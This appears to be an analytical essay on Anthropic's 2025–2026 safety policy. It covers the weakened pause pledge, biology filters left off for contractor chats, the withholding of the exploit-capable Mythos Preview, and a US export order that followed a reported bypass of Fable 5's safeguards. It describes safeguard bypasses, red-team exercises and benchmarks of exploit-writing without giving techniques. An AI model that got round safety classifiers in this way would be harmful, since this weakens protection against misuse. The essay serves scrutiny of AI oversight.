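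Anthropic's own account suggests a large change since then. In September 2026 it said that Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but its newer models were different. This does not settle whether Opus 4 needed its safeguards in 2025, because those were meant mainly to prevent misuse by people with little training.

### Anthropic's two thresholds in 2026

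Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and the help a model could give people with basic technical training. For CB-1, Anthropic still follows the precautionary rule and maintains its ASL-3 safeguards without claiming proof that a model has crossed the threshold.

CB-2 covers new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the rare expertise needed to develop them, so that a team with, for example, millions of dollars and several recent PhDs could do with the model what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

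Anthropic applied this test to Claude Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). It acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic had changed the definition two weeks earlier, on May 26, to "better track the threat model of concern". Its first threshold of this kind, written in March 2025, covered models that could "substantially uplift" weapons programs run by moderately resourced states. Mythos 5, as Anthropic describes it, would very much seem to cross that earlier threshold.

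The change could have innocent explanations. Anthropic had already rewritten the whole policy in February, and "uplift" is vague enough that almost any useful model might qualify. The new wording is more precise. The change also had less practical effect than it might seem, because the policy's main response to a CB-2 model is to apply safeguards to a wider range of biology, and Anthropic had already done that for its newer models. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the evidence on Mythos 5 influenced the definition, and Anthropic explains the change in only one clause of its list of revisions.

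### Safeguards that were switched off

A cautious rating protects people only if the safeguards are working. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its safeguards had not been working for about eleven months on conversations with contractors who rate its models' answers. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the biology classifiers did not run on the contractors' platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

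Someone had applied an internal-only setting that turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and many of those firms could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes. Anthropic admitted that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the firms. It later had another of its models review everything the contractors had written during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own staff had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers.

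During those eleven months Anthropic published its first Risk Report and cited its ASL-3 safeguards as a success of its policy. Outsiders had no way to know about the gap. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic's post on the July 2025 launch, had similarly called any claim that OpenAI met its standard for safeguards against theft "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Anthropic found and published its own failure, under a policy that requires it to report when its safeguards depart from what it has described. It introduced that requirement in February 2026, in the same rewrite that removed its best-known promise.

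### The end of the pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. The February 24, 2026 version dropped this commitment. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it did so because of "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

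Anthropic's longer explanation has three parts. First, if one careful company stops, less careful companies set the pace, and the world may be no safer. Second, governments had not acted as Anthropic had hoped, because US politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Third, Anthropic had found that some of the protections it would need for stronger models may be impossible for a single company. It cites a study by RAND, a research organization, which found that full protection against theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible".

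The weak evidence on biology contributed too. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it had added safeguards because it could not rule out a danger, and that uncertainty did not persuade anyone else. The precautionary rule let Anthropic act early on doubtful evidence and left it without the strong public case that a joint pause would have needed.

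Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model in two situations, both limited to models powerful enough to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but a biology result alone would not oblige it to stop.

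Some of the earlier revisions had also relaxed the rules. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and stopped specifying the tests in advance. In May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the biological danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Other changes made the rules stricter. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, discloses when it has removed something from the public version, and lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review. Without such a demand, the policy requires an outside review only if a model is past the AI research threshold and the company has cut so much from the report that readers could not assess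 its conclusions.

OpenAI adopted a similar exception before Anthropic did. Since April 2025, its framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely hold this view, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. GovAI, an AI governance research center, confirms in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy did commit the company to pause.

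Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a living document, and that it announced the change before it reached the point where it would have had to pause. The first reply is weak, because a pledge to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. The second is better, because quietly ignoring the pledge later would have done more damage. Anthropic may also be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but that was equally true in 2023, when it made the promise and already had competitors.

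Anthropic revised its policy publicly and listed the changes, but it loosened the limits on itself while reporting that its models were becoming more dangerous. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the trust, so nobody outside the company's own structure can refuse one. The company can therefore decide what its own policy requires, as presidents did when they extended the 2001 war authorization to new enemies without changing its wording.

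## Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to crash or take over a computer. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led to the decision. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, attributes the decision to the model's hacking skills and not to the policy. Outsiders therefore had no published threshold to compare the decision with.

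### The announcement of April 7

Anthropic set out its main claims in *Project Glasswing* (2026), writing that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said that in a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

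Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that selected organizations could use the model to find and repair software flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

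Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, assesses the separate risk that the model might act harmfully without anyone asking it to. It rates that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

### Who could test which claim

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), members of the Anthropic team that tested the model, provided the technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*.

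Any competent programmer could check the flaws that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video program, though Carlini and colleagues conceded that it was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working attack. These examples were real, but Anthropic had picked them, and more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

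Anthropic published hashes of its reports on some of the secret flaws. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Any change to the document changes the string, and nobody can work backward from the string to the text. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had written it by April. The hash cannot show that the flaw is serious, or how many other reports were wrong. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developers. But Anthropic decided when to report, so there was no deadline for flaws it had not yet reported.

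The claim of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if that rate held, more than a thousand further flaws would be critical and thousands more would be of high severity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* put the small number of reviews in its headline. A bigger weakness is that the sample was not random, because Anthropic sent reviewers the most severe reports first. A random sample of 198 would have put the true rate within about four percentage points of 89%. The 89% figure also measures agreement about severity, not how many reports were false alarms.

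Outsiders could rerun the benchmark tests only if Anthropic gave them the model. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, scored 66.6%. In a test with flaws from the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 wrote two in several hundred attempts.

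Nobody could test the forecast that a general release would lead to serious attacks, because Anthropic withheld the model. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 had the same problem. Anthropic had stronger evidence, since its model had found flaws in real software, which is close to what an attacker does. But the damage would also depend on how many attackers used the model, whether safeguards stopped them, and how fast developers issued patches. Anthropic did not estimate the probability of harm in its announcement.

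### The critics' case

In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, noted that Anthropic had supplied no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate (the share of a tool's warnings that are wrong). She added that withholding the model let Anthropic look responsible while preventing experts from checking its claims. Another expert in the article, Henry Ajder, thought the claims were substantial.

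The false-positive rate matters because a person has to examine every report. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie cited research on similar models that caught nearly every real flaw but also reported flaws in correct code. They called Anthropic's examples a "highlight reel". Carlini and colleagues had a partial answer for flaws in how a program handles memory. A standard tool can confirm whether these flaws make the program misbehave, and with that check they had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg. Other kinds of flaw are harder to confirm.

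Schneier and Lie also worried about software that was probably rare in the model's training data, such as medical devices and industrial control systems. The model might do badly on such software by itself, but an attacker who knew the field could get better results from it than Anthropic's testers had.

The Firefox result was narrower than it sounded. A polemical blog post, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, works through the numbers in the system card. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed. It ran the model five times on each group without the browser's sandbox, which normally confines an attack. The model succeeded in 181 of the 250 runs (72.4%), nearly always by using the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. The blogger concluded that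 the model was hardly better than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That conclusion goes too far because it ignores partial successes. According to kuber.studio's *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model That's Too Dangerous*, Mythos Preview still scored 85.2% without the two flaws when partial successes counted. It also turned four different flaws into full attacks, while Opus 4.6 managed only one, unreliably. Mythos Preview seems to have been much better than Opus 4.6 at getting partway into a program, but it usually needed an easy flaw to get all the way.

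Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime skeptic of large language models, thought Mythos was close to the existing trend. He also collected security researchers' doubts, some of which appear in Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. Newport, a computer scientist, pointed out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws. He called the gain of about 16 points on CyberGym "solid incremental progress".

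AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, tested eight cheaper public models on one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and all eight found it. A reader commenting on Newport's article quoted AISLE's caveats. AISLE had given the models only the relevant piece of code, often with a hint, and it described the results as an upper limit on what they could do if they had to search a whole program unaided. Newport also presented a similar finding by the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as separate evidence, but the reader pointed out that the Hugging Face head had only been quoting AISLE. The president's briefings on Iraq also presented repeated evidence as if it were separate.

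### The commercial motive and the case for secrecy

The announcement was also good advertising for the model. After the free period, Mythos Preview would cost participants $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. The $100 million was credit for using Anthropic's product, so only the $4 million in donations was cash. The flyingpenguin post adds that none of the partners' launch endorsements mentioned a specific flaw.

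On the other hand, Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the model to everyone. Its motive is a good reason to want independent tests, but nobody can predict their results from it.

Anthropic also had a sound reason to delay the details. An attacker who learns of an unpatched flaw can use it, so security researchers conventionally give developers 90 days to fix it before publishing. If a patch comes sooner, they wait about 45 days for users to install it. The convention covers descriptions of individual flaws, not totals. If Anthropic had counted the model's false alarms by April 7, it could have published the number without helping an attacker. It published its first such figures 45 days after that date.

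### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The best independent evidence on the model's hacking ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Anthropic gave AISI early access, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI had been running such tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* uses two kinds of test. In one, capture-the-flag exercises, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos Preview did about as well as rivals such as GPT-5.4 on apprentice-level tasks.

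The difference was larger in a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 was the next best, with an average of 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. A newer version of the model, which AISI tested in May, completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

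With only ten attempts, the newer version would do this much better on the company network about one time in five by luck, even if the two versions were equally able. Its success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence of improvement.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. On this measure, Marcus and Newport were probably wrong to see Mythos Preview as an ordinary step. But GPT-5.5's result also means that another company had a comparable model within weeks, so Anthropic's restriction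 could give defenders only a little extra time.

AISI's simulated networks were much easier to attack than a well-run real one. They had no staff watching for intruders and little software to detect them, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI had also given the model access to the network at the start. A careless attacker could therefore score well in the simulation but fail against a bank whose staff noticed the intrusion and shut it out. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, and said it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

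The tests may also have understated the model's ability, because AISI capped the computing budget for each attempt and the model's performance was still improving with more computing at the cap. The published results do not cover Anthropic's claim about thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software.

### How many of the flaws proved real

In its first progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Outsiders cannot check that total because most of the partners' findings are in private code.

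The open-source projects are easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what happens to each batch of findings. The May figures below are from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
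| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November column includes findings by other Claude models, so nobody can use it to measure Mythos Preview alone.

The dashboard roughly meets Khlaaf's request for a false-positive rate. Reviewers rejected about 9% of the findings they examined by May and about 6% by November. But the reviewers worked for Anthropic, and the model had screened its own reports before anyone else saw them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "real" includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that developers do not intend to fix. The dashboard does not include the comparison with existing security tools that Khlaaf also requested.

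The severity ratings held up less well. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for 62.4%, lower than the April figure of 89% had implied. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared Claude's ratings with the developers' in the public ledger that accompanies the dashboard. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, but the developers agreed on that level for only 51.3%.

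Even so, the claim of thousands of serious flaws is probably true. By May the model had rated 6,202 open-source findings high or critical. If the reviewed findings are typical, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious by the reviewers' standard and about 3,500 by the developers'.

Garrity also found that the dashboard reported 421 patched flaws when the ledger listed 202, and that the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. The number of withdrawn and duplicate entries is weak evidence for his doubts about Anthropic's rate of real findings, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details or learns that the flaw was already known. His example of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, is stronger evidence. The model reported five flaws to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, who found that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary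 bug, and one was a real security flaw.

Anthropic was also slow to follow its own schedule at first. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit with no details published. By November, Anthropic had filled in many more entries. It had also lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of each other.

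Mozilla's fixes to Firefox are better evidence than any of these counts. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that it found while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla knows its own code and had to do the repairs itself, so it had little reason to accept false alarms. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. Both results appear in Anthropic's May report, which gives no such count for Chrome or Safari, although their makers, Google and Apple, are partners in the project.

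By November developers had patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026) that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic explained that volunteers maintain much open-source software, that they take about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and that some had asked it to slow down. It added that some developers issue patches without announcing them, so its count is probably too low.

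The backlog of unpatched flaws keeps growing. Between May 22 and November 2, Claude models found about 91 possible flaws a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day and developers patched about three. This gap supports Anthropic's argument that defenders needed a head start. It also means that the head start has achieved much less than one would expect from the number of discoveries, and that Anthropic now holds a large private list of unpatched flaws.

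### How governments and banks responded

Almost none of this evidence was public when governments and companies had to respond. JPMorganChase was already a partner on the day of the announcement. Soon afterward Thomas Friedman wrote in the New York Times that every criminal and terrorist group would be able to hack major infrastructure if the model became widely available. Six weeks later Anthropic reported that an unnamed partner bank had used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which is useful but has little to do with finding flaws in software.

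According to Stephenson Harwood, governments disagreed about the model but agreed that they needed independent verification. Britain could get that verification because it had AISI and Anthropic was willing to cooperate. But *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, cites a POLITICO report that Anthropic had largely left the European Union out of its discussions, and it was unclear whether the EU's AI Office had any access to the model.

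Regulators had little legal power to use. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, requires signatories to finish a full risk assessment two weeks before they put a model like Mythos Preview on the European market. Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general sale, so the rule may not have applied. Until August 2, the European Commission also could not fine a company for refusing access. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but it does not forbid them to release a dangerous model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

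Some responses made sense whether or not Anthropic had exaggerated the threat. AISI advised organizations to install updates promptly, control who can log in to their systems, and keep good records of activity. These measures cost little and also protect against human attackers. A US export order in June was far more drastic and led to the suspension of the model's successors.

Schneier and Lie objected most strongly that a private company was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, while people who depended on the rest had no say. Anthropic later added about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). In April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. In October it moved the Glasswing members into its own Cyber Verification Program, where security teams apply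 to Anthropic for one of three levels of access.

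## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, which had classifiers meant to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

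In June, two months after Anthropic made a claim about danger that governments could not check, the government made one that Anthropic, its customers and Congress could not check.

### Eighteen days offline

Most of these dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

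| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have found a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requires a license for any foreign national's access, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
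| June 26 | Lutnick lets "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5; Fable 5 stays offline |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdraws the license requirement for both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users around the world |

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also competes with it. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. Jassy then happened to mention it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of every company's leading models, not only Anthropic's. Politico's source said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

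Accounts of the next day conflict too. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the bypass or take the model down, according to Business Standard's *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*. A dated list of calls and messages would show which account is right.

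Outsiders can at least check when the shutdown happened. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison had a script querying Fable 5 about once a minute, and it logged the first failure at 9:59 p.m. (Willison 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). That was more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived, so the 90 minutes probably ran out before Lutnick sent the letter, which fits Nolan's order of events.

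### What Lutnick wrote and what he left out

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on civilian technology that has military uses. Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce often sends such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers and does not publish them. The public could read this one only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on June 16.

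Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before sending either model abroad or giving any "foreign person" access to it, wherever that person was. The term covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's engineers. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a license. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it.

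Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS demand a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will use or obtain an item. He asserted that risk, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* in iTnews, but gave no facts to support it. He did not say what a foreign service might do with the models or whether one had tried. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

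Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, explained a little more in July, when he testified to a House committee. Asked about Jassy, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to a different part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but Kessler said BIS did not need their agreement to send a letter. S&P Global's account of his testimony includes no findings from the evaluation.

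### How dangerous was the bypass?

Sacks called the danger grave and said the bypass made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor software flaws, all already known.

Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

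Outside specialists mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has advised the government, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also reviewed the research and sided with Anthropic. About 100 specialists signed an open letter stating that the government had acted "without any real risk to justify it", according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. These specialists had lost a tool they wanted back, and Anthropic had chosen Moussouris, so they were not neutral. But if they were wrong, any official with the report and a GPT-5.5 account could easily have shown it.

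Anthropic's comparison with weaker models showed that Amazon's researchers had not drawn out anything special, but testing whether the same technique could have done so requires harder targets. Finding a flaw that every model can find doesn't measure how good the best model is. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but neither Anthropic nor the government has published a test that would let outsiders confirm this.

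Another source of disagreement is that the industry has no common scale for the severity of a bypass. After the episode Anthropic proposed one, with four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attack then requires;
- how easily someone could discover the technique.

On the evidence so far, this bypass would score low on the first two criteria and high on at least the last, since Moussouris found it easy. That would alarm an official concerned mainly with how many people could do it, but not an engineer concerned with what they would gain. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and ranking capability gain first favors its side of the argument, though most security specialists would probably do the same.

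Officials may have had reasons they did not publish. Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorized test. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* notes that no agency has confirmed this. If Warner's account is true, it would explain why officials feared any gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but it is not evidence that the gap was large. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the same bypass. That would have been by far the best reason for the order, but Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

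Two facts weaken the government's case. An official told The Information that the administration was unlikely to restrict other companies' models in the same way, although some of them could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. According to a person close to Anthropic, the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. CEPA, a policy institute, writes that the United States and Britain both reviewed the model beforehand. Officials may change their minds when someone finds a new problem, but they could then explain what the first review missed.

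Anthropic's conduct, or its reputation with the administration, may be part of the explanation. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. It had also spent two months warning that models like this one could damage national security if they spread, which made it harder to object when officials took that risk seriously.

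### What the fix and the promises prove

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic would have wanted to block even a trivial technique, because its best models were off the market until the government was satisfied. The fix is therefore almost no evidence of how dangerous the technique was.

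Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, it is unclear which evaluation Kessler had in mind when he named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks. CAISI may have tested the old safeguards only after the order, or officials may have thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for this model. The public knows CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic, but law firms have since repeated it as an independent finding.

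The bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted users. He then allowed Mythos 5 to return first. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the model. But those partners had been using it before June 12, and the government has not explained why they had to lose access for two weeks.

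In his June 30 letter, Lutnick based his decision on an updated evaluation of the diversion risk, which Commerce did not publish, and on three commitments by Anthropic. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its strongest models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

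None of these promises is specific to the bypass. They resemble the voluntary steps President Trump had asked AI companies to take in a June 2 executive order, which included showing the government new models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic says it had been working with officials on that approach for ten weeks, so it might have agreed to most of this anyway. But it had gone 18 days without its best products when it agreed, so the agreement was not entirely voluntary.

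Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if "circumstances change" or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Commerce set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm represented a customer suing over the order, but it quotes the letter accurately enough for readers to judge the terms.

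### Who could challenge the order while it lasted

Anthropic could have applied for licenses, but it could not identify the foreign users they would cover, and the agency was reportedly no longer issuing licenses on time. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) complained in July about those delays. Anthropic negotiated instead, speaking with officials nearly every day and sending engineers to the Commerce Department on June 15. It also had the advantage of holding much of the evidence, because it had Amazon's report and could run the tests itself.

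Commerce had not notified Anthropic's customers, and they had no part in the talks. One of them, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23. It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that Commerce had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The 2018 export control law exempts BIS from the ordinary court review of agency decisions, which leaves challengers with narrower arguments. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case before the court ruled.

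Congress was even slower. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026) published. They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, the date officials first warned Anthropic, and the criteria for lifting the requirement. They also asked whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard. They wanted answers by June 26 and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary, so secrecy was no reason to withhold them. Kessler's testimony covered a few of these points in mid-July, two weeks after the models had returned.

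At that hearing the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Courts took years to rule on the NSA's phone records program, but it was still running when they did. An 18-day suspension ends before a court or committee can examine it, and the government can still use the same power again.

### Is using a model an export?

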